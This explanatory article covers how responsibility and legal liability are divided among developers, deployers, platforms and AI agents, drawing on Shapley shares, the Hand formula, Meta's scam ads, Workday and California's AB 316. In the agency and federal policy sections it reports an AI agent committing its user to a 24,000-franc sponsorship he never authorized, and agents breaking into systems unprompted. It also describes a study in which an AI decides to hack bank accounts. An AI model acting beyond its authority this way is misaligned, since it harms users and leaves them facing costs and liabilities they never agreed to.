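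Mu and Najib's model has a clear advantage for markets because it lets each agent have its own goals. Each agent weighs its reward against the responsibility it would bear, and Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. A regulator could use the model to examine how bidders would behave if they were held accountable for their shares of responsibility.

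### Three choices that change the shares

The 2021 blame rules assume that the agents share a goal, but the warehouse employer and the shoe seller have different goals. If the aim is to maximize the number of women who see the job ad, the best joint plan has the shoe seller withdraw, and its lost sales are not counted. Blame can still be calculated, but "inefficiency" no longer means that a team performed badly. For rivals, it is safer to divide the measured harm without judging what they should have achieved together.

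The shares also depend on the baseline. Suppose the investigator uses the 40% baseline mentioned earlier, which makes the total shortfall 20 points. M and C together produce 2 of them, C and R together produce 6, and no factor alone produces any. The Shapley shares become 5 for M, 8 for C and 7 for R. The agency now has the largest share, which the rivals had under the 50% baseline.

Shares also depend on how the investigator groups the parties. Suppose two firms, not one, chose the agency's settings. Nothing about the ad or its audience changes, but the Shapley shares do:

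| Who chose the settings | Developer | Agency side | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 6.67 | 9.67 | 13.67 |
| Two firms, and both had to agree | 4.50 | 13.00 | 12.50 |
| Two firms, and either could have imposed them | 8.83 | 6.33 | 14.83 |

In the second row, the joint effects require both firms, and each firm counts as a separate party, so the agency side is assigned a larger share of those effects. In the third row, each firm makes the other unnecessary. A company could therefore reduce its share by hiring a second contractor to duplicate the first. To prevent this, an investigator can first divide the harm among independent businesses, then divide each business's share among the firms and teams inside it.

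### A causal share is not a share of blame

The rivals have the largest share of the 30 points, and they did nothing unlawful. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) criticizes Shapley-based methods for putting more blame on whoever contributes more, and instead judges the parties by what each should have known. If an AI grades an essay wrongly without asking for a human check, the paper holds the designer of the checking mechanism partly responsible, even if the human would have made the same mistake. That may be a fair judgment about the design, but it is not a claim about what caused the wrong grade.

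Chockler and Halpern keep the two ideas apart by defining blame as the degree of responsibility a party could have expected before it acted. They picture ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle, they can't tell which, holds a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In symbols, with Pr(s) the probability the party gave to situation s,

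degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × degree of responsibility in s

If the warehouse harm begins at 20 points, the developer's degree of responsibility is 1. If the developer had thought there was a 10% chance that someone would use its model this way in a market like this one, and no chance of contributing to such a harm otherwise, its degree of blame would be 0.1. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care less about what a party believed than about what it should have known. A doctor who never learned of a drug's well-documented side effects gets no blame if judged by what they believed, but a great deal if judged by what they should have known. The formula works with either standard, so someone has to choose one before using it.

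### Which method to use

The choice depends on what the investigator wants to find out:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| What could this party have prevented by itself? | Remove one factor |
| How much of a measured harm goes to each party? | Shapley value |
| Was this party decisive, or one of many, compared with parties in other cases? | Degree of responsibility |
| How should an operator score agents that it will reward or retrain? | Average participation |
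| How much of an action's effect came from other agents' responses? | Effect decomposition |

The Banzhaf index has few advantages here. It does not guarantee that the shares add up to the total, and it can still penalize an agent for improving.

The work grows quickly with the number of contributors. Twenty parties have more than a million combinations, and each needs an experiment, a replay or an estimate. An investigator can reduce the work by grouping parties that acted on one another's instructions, or by randomly sampling the orders in which parties are added.

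Whichever method she uses, she should choose the baseline and the grouping before calculating, then repeat the calculation with reasonable alternatives and report the range. With a 50% baseline, the developer's Shapley share was between 4.5 and 8.8 points in every version above, a narrow enough range to show that its model contributed less than the rivals' bids. Whether the agency or the rivals ranked higher depended on the baseline and the grouping, so a report that ranks them should defend those choices.

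## Deciding who was at fault

The rival advertisers account for the largest share of the warehouse ad's shortfall, 13.67 of 30 points, but few people would blame a shoe seller for trying to reach women. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of blame, so an investigator can use the list of contributors to decide whom to examine. She then has to ask what each contributor knew or should have foreseen, what it controlled, what prevention would have cost, and what it gained.

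### Knowledge, control, cost and gain

Knowledge includes whatever a party would have learned by taking ordinary care. The agency can't excuse itself by saying it never opened the platform's report on who saw the ad. It is harder to decide how specific the foresight has to be. Hardly anyone foresees the details of a harm, so it is fairer to ask whether a party could have foreseen harm of that kind. The developer could not have predicted this employer's ad, but it could have predicted that someone would use its click model to advertise jobs, and researchers had been publishing evidence of skewed job ads since 2019.

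A party is usually at fault only if it had both knowledge and control. It controls whatever it could have changed by its own decision. Based on the removal figures, the agency could have cut the shortfall by 20 points and the developer by 14. The rivals controlled their bids but did not know the job ad existed. The employer wanted equal treatment but chose neither the bids nor the settings. If it had read weekly reports that women were getting 20% of the views and said nothing to the agency, it would be partly at fault too.

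Cost matters because nobody has to take every possible precaution. Gain is the weakest of the four criteria, since the rivals also made money and did nothing wrong. But a profit can help explain why a party ignored a warning, and it makes a claim that the party couldn't afford prevention harder to believe. An investigator should not count the loss of income that came from the harm itself as a cost of prevention. For example, if a pawnbroker starts checking for stolen goods, the sales of stolen goods he loses should not count as a cost of checking.

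### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand wrote the comparison of cost and risk as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. He concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear part of the loss.

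Suppose the dental clinic's AI assistant, which manages appointments, has a 2% chance each year of wrongly canceling an urgent visit, and that the patient would lose $50,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year. If a confirmation call would prevent the error, the clinic is careless to skip it if it costs $300 a year, but not if it costs $3,000. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the comparison should use the reduction in expected loss. A call that caught only half the errors would reduce the expected loss by $500 a year, which still justifies spending $300.

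For the warehouse ad, suppose each point of shortfall costs women $100 in lost job opportunities. The costs below are invented, and in each row the other parties are assumed to act as before.

| Party | Precaution | Cost per campaign | Shortfall prevented | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Correct the model's skewed predictions | $500 | 14 points | $1,400 |
| Agency | Buy views at one price for everyone | $600 | 20 points | $2,000 |
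| Rivals | Bid the same for women as for men | $5,000 | 18 points | $1,800 |
| Platform | Adjust the job ad's bids | $400 | 26 points | $2,600 |

The developer, the agency and the platform all fail Hand's test, and the rivals pass. The developer's result depends on how many job campaigns it could foresee. Its cost of $500 per campaign comes from spreading a $50,000 correction over 100 campaigns. If it could have expected only 20, the cost would be $2,500 each, and the developer would pass.

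The result also depends on the dollar value of a point. At $20 a point, only the platform fails. There is no objective price for never hearing about a job, and a price based on lost wages would give less protection to people applying for badly paid work. The formula also does not determine whether a party owed anyone care. If the rivals could have evened out their bids for $1,500, they would fail the test even though they had no way of knowing which ads theirs had displaced.

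### The cheapest cost avoider

When several parties fail Hand's test, the investigator may want to know which of them should have acted. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. He called this party the cheapest cost avoider. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and the others don't have to spend money on precautions of their own.

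In the table, this is the platform. Once it has spent $400, the remaining shortfall is only 4 points, worth $400, so it makes no sense for the developer to spend $500 or the agency $600. The platform is also well placed to act because only it sees all the bids.

Calabresi's test is for deciding who should bear a cost, and the answer can be a party that did nothing wrong. The agency may also be tempted to use the test as an excuse and say that the platform should have dealt with the problem. That is a good defense if the platform was correcting job ads or the agency had reason to think it was. But if the agency knew that the platform was doing nothing, its own $600 precaution was still worth taking.

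### Who should answer for the rivals' share?

Of the rivals' 13.67 points, 10 come from their bids alone, and the other 3.67 are their share of effects that also needed the agency's settings. The agency could have prevented those 3.67 points, along with its own 9.67 and the model's 6.67, for a total of 20. It knew that the employer wanted equal treatment, and changing the settings was cheap, so it is fair to hold the agency at fault for all 20. The developer may share the fault for the 14 points it could have prevented.

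Neither of them could have removed the last 10 points by changing the model or the settings. The employer could not have bid more for women, because platforms ban targeting job ads by gender. That leaves the platform, which should answer for most of those 10 points if it knew that competition was keeping job ads from women and could have corrected this for $400. A large platform would find it hard to argue that no such correction exists, because Meta has a system, VRS, that adjusts the bids of such ads. A small platform that doesn't know its viewers' sex might have to spend thousands of dollars on a correction, and then nobody would be at fault for those points.

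The platform could also have prevented much of what the agency caused, so both are at fault for some of the same points. Two parties can each be fully at fault for the same harm, so fault doesn't have to add up to 30 as Shapley shares do.

### Scam ads on Meta's platforms

The warehouse platform's knowledge and costs are assumptions. For Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the evidence is unusually detailed. In November and December 2025 Reuters published a series of reports on internal company documents, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. The reports describe how Meta dealt with advertisers it suspected of fraud:

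- **Bans.** Automated systems estimated the chance that an advertiser was committing fraud. Meta banned the advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95%.
- **Higher prices.** From 2024, likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win an ad auction. Meta called these "penalty bids."
- **Revenue.** In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Another document put revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year.
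- **Limits on enforcement.** In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million.

The 95% threshold protects honest advertisers from mistaken bans, but it also lets many scammers continue. If 100 advertisers each have an estimated 90% chance of being fraudulent and the estimates are accurate, about 90 of them are scammers, yet Meta would ban none of the 100. If the only choice were between banning an advertiser and doing nothing, a 95% threshold would make sense only if wrongly banning an honest business were 19 times as bad as letting a scammer continue.

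Penalty bids were a middle option with mixed effects. Suppose a scammer bids $1.00 for a view and an honest shop bids 60 cents. Normally the scammer wins and pays 60 cents. If the platform counts only 80% of the scammer's bid, the scammer still wins but pays 75 cents. If the platform counts only half, the shop wins. A small penalty therefore earns the platform more from the same scam ad, while a large one keeps the viewer from seeing it. Reuters reported that under the program, Meta sold fewer scam ads but made more money from each.

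### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a "selective view" and that the 10.1% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue afterwards. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% over 18 months.

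In early 2026, Rima Amin, a security manager at Meta, said that "real scams" might have brought in 3% to 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for* (2026). That would be $5 billion to $7 billion.

Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. Meta planned to raise the share of its ad revenue that comes from advertisers with verified identities from 70% to 90% by the end of 2026. According to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*, when asked why it wasn't aiming for 100%, Meta said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Its director of global threat disruption, David Agranovich, added that scams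 are bad for business because they undermine trust in advertising. That is probably true over many years, but the documents focused on revenue over the next few quarters.

### Separating the contributions

The scammers are the most clearly at fault, because they set out to steal. That does not clear anyone else, since the harm also depended on Meta's software and its managers' decisions.

| Contributor | What it added | How to test its effect |
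|---|---|---|
| Scammers | False offers, and new accounts after a ban | Trace the payments and identities behind the accounts |
| Detection model | Fraud estimates that were too low for some scams | Check what estimate each confirmed scam received before it ran |
| Auction and ad delivery | More scam ads for people who had clicked on one before | Switch off personalization for suspected advertisers |
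| Management | The ban threshold, the revenue limit and exemptions for some accounts | Apply a lower threshold to past cases and count the scams and honest ads it would have stopped |

The detection model's estimates help separate its errors from management's. Suppose three confirmed scam ads had received estimates of 30%, 90% and 97%. The model missed the 30% ad, which raises the question of whether Meta had spent enough on detection. The model caught the 90% ad, but the ad ran because its estimate was below the threshold for a ban. The 97% ad should have led to a ban, so something else must have kept it up, possibly the protection Meta gave large Chinese ad agencies. Reuters reported that these agencies' suspect ads stayed active until a person reviewed them, which could take days.

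Meta's tools may also have helped write some of the ads. The reporter Jeff Horwitz placed test ads asking whether people wanted a 10% weekly return. Meta's AI offered ten variations, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He turned them down, but a scammer could have accepted them.

### How far was Meta at fault?

Knowledge is the easiest criterion to apply, because Meta itself was estimating the scale of the problem. Meta also had a good deal of control. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the figure had risen to about 16%. Other things may have changed too, but the fall and rebound suggest that enforcement made a large difference. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble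 their efforts worldwide.

The cost of prevention is more open to dispute. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking the unverified ones could cost up to 4.8% of revenue, about $7.9 billion a year. In its tests in places that required verification, scam ads immediately fell by as much as 29%. Victims' total losses are unknown, but scammers who stay in business presumably take in more than they spend on ads. If scammers spent $5 billion to $7 billion, their victims lost at least that much, and a 29% cut would save victims roughly $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year. That is close to the $2 billion cost of verification, and the true losses are probably much higher.

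Whether Meta fails Hand's test therefore depends largely on the lost revenue. Revenue from honest businesses that failed or refused verification should count as a cost, but revenue from scammers should not, for the same reason that the pawnbroker's lost sales don't. Nobody outside Meta knows how the 4.8% divides between the two groups. A fair test would also compare verifying everywhere with verifying nowhere, because verification in one country moves some of the harm elsewhere. When Taiwan required it, Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often to people in other places.

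In the documents, Meta also compared the wrong things, weighing lost revenue against fines to work out what was best for itself. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to one document, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the most legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost. But L in Hand's formula is the loss to everyone harmed, so it includes the victims' savings whether or not a regulator notices. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced to.

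On this evidence, the case against Meta is strongest for ads it kept selling after its own systems had rated them as probable fraud, and weaker for scams that a reasonable detection system would have missed. This assessment could change if the quoted passages read differently in the context of the full documents.

Several plaintiffs have asked courts to decide whether Meta is at fault. The Consumer Federation of America sued the company in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Santa Clara County, California, followed in May, seeking penalties and repayment of victims' losses. The county alleges that Meta let middlemen sell accounts that were protected against enforcement, according to the Miami Herald. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case. It wants Meta to hand over its profits from scam ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits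 from scam ads*).

Meta has also won some early rulings. In June, a federal judge threw out a suit over fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Another judge dismissed two suits over nearly $30 million in investors' losses because federal securities law barred the state claims, as Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports. That reason is unrelated to whether Meta was careful. In a separate appeal, Meta argues that it never promised the "impossible task" of keeping every misleading ad from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). This is a fair answer to a claim that Meta should have stopped every scam, but it doesn't address complaints about scams Meta had already flagged.

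### How people assign blame

Jurors and the public do not work through formulas, so it helps to know how they judge such cases. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with 689 recruits in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved, and how well it could have foreseen the result. Different groups read different versions, with these average ratings:

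| Version of the story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, person does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

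People mostly blamed whoever chose the crime. When a human and an AI were involved, one ordering the crime and the other carrying it out, people blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as having less freedom to refuse.

Another experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer skipped the tests. People judged the developer about equally harshly in both versions. They rated the developer about as much a cause as the malicious user when it released the system despite the test results, and about as much a cause as the AI when it skipped the tests. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

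The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this split cut the user's average blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Dividing the agency into two firms changed the Shapley shares in a similar way. A lawyer who describes an AI system as several components may therefore reduce a jury's blame of the user without adding any new fact about what the user did.

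All five experiments used versions of the same story about a crime, which involved no market, so they may not predict how people would judge an ad auction. They do show that people readily blame an AI system, even though it cannot answer for the harm.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people can wrongly blame the human nearest to an automated system for its failures, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

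One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made mistakes, but years of automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height. The safety driver in the Uber case, described at the start, was in a similar position.

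Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed the AI more when it had chosen the crime, so their results don't confirm that people always blame the nearest human. But their stories did not include a supervisor who was supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, the role Elish worried about.

At Meta, the nearest human might be a reviewer who let a scam ad through. Before blaming that reviewer, an investigator should ask how many ads the reviewer had to check that day, whether the fraud estimate was on the screen, and whether the reviewer could remove a big customer's ad without someone else's permission. Reuters reported that in 2025 safety staff wanted agreement from colleagues in charge of ad growth before closing certain accounts. A reviewer who had the time, information and authority to act but still ignored an obvious fraud deserves the blame.

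### Should conduct or profit decide?

The judgments above depend mainly on conduct. BSA, a trade group for software companies, defends this approach in *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*. It argues that the law should give developers and deployers separate duties, based on what each can know and do, and hold them liable when they fail to meet those duties. It opposes making a company pay for harm that it took reasonable care to prevent. If a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill, BSA says, it makes no sense to hold the egg supplier liable.

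The opposing view is that those who profit from a risky activity should bear its losses, even if they were not careless. Supporters argue that victims can rarely find out which precaution a company skipped, and that the company can spread the losses across its customers by raising prices. A company that pays for every loss also has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

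BSA's members sell software that other companies deploy, so they would benefit from a rule that protects suppliers. The egg example also makes the conduct view look easier than it is, because the supplier sold good eggs and had no say in the baking. A supplier that knew its eggs were probably contaminated, and charged the bakery extra instead of withdrawing them, would be at fault under BSA's own rule. Meta is more like that supplier, at least for the ads its systems had flagged, and it also keeps control of the auction after an advertiser signs up.

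A rule based on profit alone gives the wrong result in the warehouse case. The shoe seller profited from the views it won, but making it pay would punish ordinary competition and give it no guidance on what to do differently. Fault is better judged by conduct, while profit is a stronger reason for making someone pay when nobody was at fault, as under strict liability. In the warehouse case, strict liability could apply to the few points of shortfall that would remain even after the platform had made every reasonable correction.

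## Applying liability law to several contributors

Even if the agency, the developer and the platform are all found at fault, the person harmed has to seek compensation through a claim that a court recognizes. Her choice of claim affects whom she can sue and whether one defendant may have to cover another's share.

### The steps of a negligence claim

Negligence is the ordinary claim for harm caused by carelessness. The dental clinic's AI assistant makes a simpler example of it than the warehouse ad. Suppose the clinic needs to move a patient's urgent appointment. The assistant passes the task to a booking agent built by a second company, which picks a messaging agent built by a third. The message goes to an old phone number, the patient misses the new appointment, and her infection spreads. If she sues, an American court will ask roughly these questions about each defendant:

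1. Did it owe her a duty of care? The clinic did, because she was its patient. The messaging company could argue that it had never dealt with her, although anyone who delivers medical reminders can foresee what a lost one might do.
2. Did it breach that duty by taking less care than it should have? Hand's comparison of cost and risk is one way to decide.
3. Did the breach cause the harm? The court usually applies the but-for test, with the exceptions described earlier.
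4. Was the harm a foreseeable result of the breach? Lawyers call this proximate cause. An intervening act, such as a hacker changing the clinic's phone list, can relieve a defendant of liability if it was unexpected enough.
5. How much of the loss should each liable defendant pay?

A negligence claim would probably not help the women who missed the warehouse job, because courts usually reject such claims from strangers to the defendant who lost only money. The women would have to rely on discrimination law, which protects job opportunities directly but applies mainly to employers and the organizations that find or select workers for them.

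Breach is hard to prove without an agreed standard for careful AI development. The law professor Ryan Calo expects courts to require people who sue AI makers to prove negligence, at least where judges see the technology as useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Another law professor, Anat Lior, points out that a court doesn't always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the court can infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker for the dental patient, because a message sent to the wrong number could have resulted from an error in the clinic's records or in any of the three agents.

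AI agents also make foreseeability harder to judge. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) notes that a developer can't predict which mistake a model will make, and a user can't predict which steps an agent will take to carry out a loose instruction. Yao accepts that asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as suggested earlier, can establish a duty of care, but argues that it doesn't help a court divide fault among several parties.

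When agents choose one another while they are working, each choice may also be an intervening act. The assistant's maker can hardly argue that the choice of a booking agent was unexpected, since it built the assistant to make such choices. The maker has a better argument if the booking agent then did something that no reasonable check would have revealed.

### Product liability and component parts

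Product liability covers harm from defective products, and American law recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, a design defect is a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, and a warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk. The maker is liable for manufacturing defects even if it was careful.

Product liability's defect categories fit AI awkwardly, because a trained model can behave badly without departing from any design specification. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants who can show that the data was poor but can't show that the developer was careless. Herbosch thinks tort law needs only limited changes of this kind. He compares the difficulty of proving causation with that in medical malpractice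 cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment.

The claimant also has to persuade the court that software is a product, and American courts disagree on this. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Congress has not enacted the bill.

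The component-parts doctrine determines when the supplier of a part is liable for harm from the finished product. In general, the supplier is liable if the part was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in fitting it into the product and the combination made the product defective. Otherwise, a supplier of sound parts is not responsible for what others build with them.

In the warehouse case, the developer would say that its model predicted clicks, as promised, and that the agency chose to use it for a job ad. If the predictions were accurate, the first route would probably fail. The second might succeed if the developer's engineers helped the agency set up its job campaigns.

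In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida applied these ideas to an upstream AI supplier. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology to the service. In May 2025 the court let most of her claims proceed past an early challenge, including a product liability claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. It treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, and no jury decided whether Google had supplied a defective part, because the companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026. A related Texas case that Yao discusses, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, also named Google as a defendant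 and technology provider.

Google's alleged contribution was at least fixed before anyone used the service. Anita Srinivasan argues in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the doctrine assumes parts that are fixed in advance, whereas one AI agent may choose another during a task. In the dental case, nobody at any of the companies decided to combine the three agents, so a court would have to decide whether the assistant's maker had "assembled" a product from parts it had never seen.

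Srinivasan suggests, as one option, presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it shows otherwise. This seems a reasonable starting point, because that developer can limit the coordinating agent to choosing from agents the developer has checked. But the presumption should be easy to rebut when the coordinating agent chose a reputable service that then failed without warning. Otherwise, a small developer might have to answer for a much larger company's mistakes.

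### Agency

In agency law, the person or business for whom an agent acts, called the principal, is usually bound by what the agent does within its authority. Vicarious liability similarly makes employers answer for their employees. An AI system can't be an agent in this legal sense because it isn't a legal person, but courts can reach much the same result by treating its output as the company's own. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot promised a customer a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that companies should answer for AI agents as they would for people doing the same work, since they would otherwise have a financial reason to replace people with software.

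It is less clear what should happen when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorized it to contact people but not to spend that much. After the organizers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

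An employer stops being liable when an employee goes on a "frolic," abandoning the job for a purpose of their own. Yao would apply this rule to AI agents that drift from what the user authorized, and would make the developer liable under product liability law. If the developer weren't liable, the rule would excuse the deployer when the agent behaved worst and leave the victim with nobody to sue.

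Agency law is even harder to apply to chains of agents. The clinic authorized its assistant to move appointments, but it did not authorize the messaging company's agent to do anything and may not know that agent exists. A business also isn't usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, so the clinic might escape liability for the booking agent's mistakes if a court treated that agent as a contractor. Srinivasan adds that if no one logged the handoffs, the patient may be unable to show which agent failed, and the court has no basis for dividing fault.

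Developers also fit poorly into this scheme. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarizes an article by the law professor Christina Lee, who calls them "shadow principals." For instance, a developer can instruct a shopping agent to favor stores that share revenue with the developer, without the shopper seeing that instruction. Agency law assigns duties to the shopper and to a human assistant, but it has no clear category for a company that influences the assistant from the background.

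### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on a vendor's liability as an agent concerns software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour, which suggests that software made the decision.

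Workday replied that it sells software and is not an employer. But the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can therefore be liable if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. The court applied the same rule whether software or a person performs the function.

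The court tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The employers would lack the knowledge needed for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be sued either, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination that had occurred.

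In the same order, the court rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an "employment agency," because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. In the warehouse case, the ad platform doesn't reject applicants, so *Mobley* is not a close precedent for suing it as the employer's agent. But the platform does help employers find applicants, so the women could argue that it is closer to an employment agency, which cannot legally refuse to refer people for work because of their sex.

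In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join together in an age-discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 it refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). In November Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminated.

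Workday's latest arguments resemble the defenses in the warehouse case. Workday says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also argues that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a but-for argument, because Workday is implying that the applicants would have fared no better without the features. Rejection rates for comparable jobs would make the argument stronger. Most applications end in rejection or silence, so similar reports about both groups of employers could hide a real difference in those rates.

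Workday also says that the data the applicants obtained contains no ages and that their expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If the data does lack ages, the applicants have the problem described earlier, that a pattern of discrimination can't be measured when the records omit the relevant personal detail.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, such a defendant may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office called the law a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

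AB 316 leaves most other defenses in place. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments in September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on these defenses. AB 316 also does not create a new claim, so the injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect, or some other wrong.

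Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which of them loses the defense that its AI acted alone. The law's wording, though, seems to deny that defense to every company that developed, modified or used the harmful AI. The larger gap is that the companies can still blame one another. The assistant's maker can say that the booking company was careless, and the booking company can say the same about the messaging company.

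### Federal policy and proposed laws

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This policy depends on existing law covering the harm, and several experts doubt that it does. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." In December, Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) also found essential gaps in that law, especially for model developers.

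The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to access a computer intentionally. When an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, prosecutors may find no person with the necessary intent. Law professor Paul Ohm told senators that ordinary tort and consumer protection law could reach some of these cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

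The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already has power over unfair and deceptive business practices. On September 25, 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies should not talk about AI agents as if they were people who could take the blame. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that Ferguson wanted no new laws yet and stressed the value of audit trails. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) gives a similar account.

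Ferguson's comparison works well when a deployer gives an instruction and the agent follows it. It gives less guidance when the agent does something nobody asked for, or when three companies' agents each follow instructions and their combined actions cause harm. It also implies more responsibility for users than for developers. In 2024, Ferguson opposed penalizing Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, for what its customers might do with it. The FTC has since cancelled its order against Rytr. His remarks do not bind courts, but the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR may show how he applies them.

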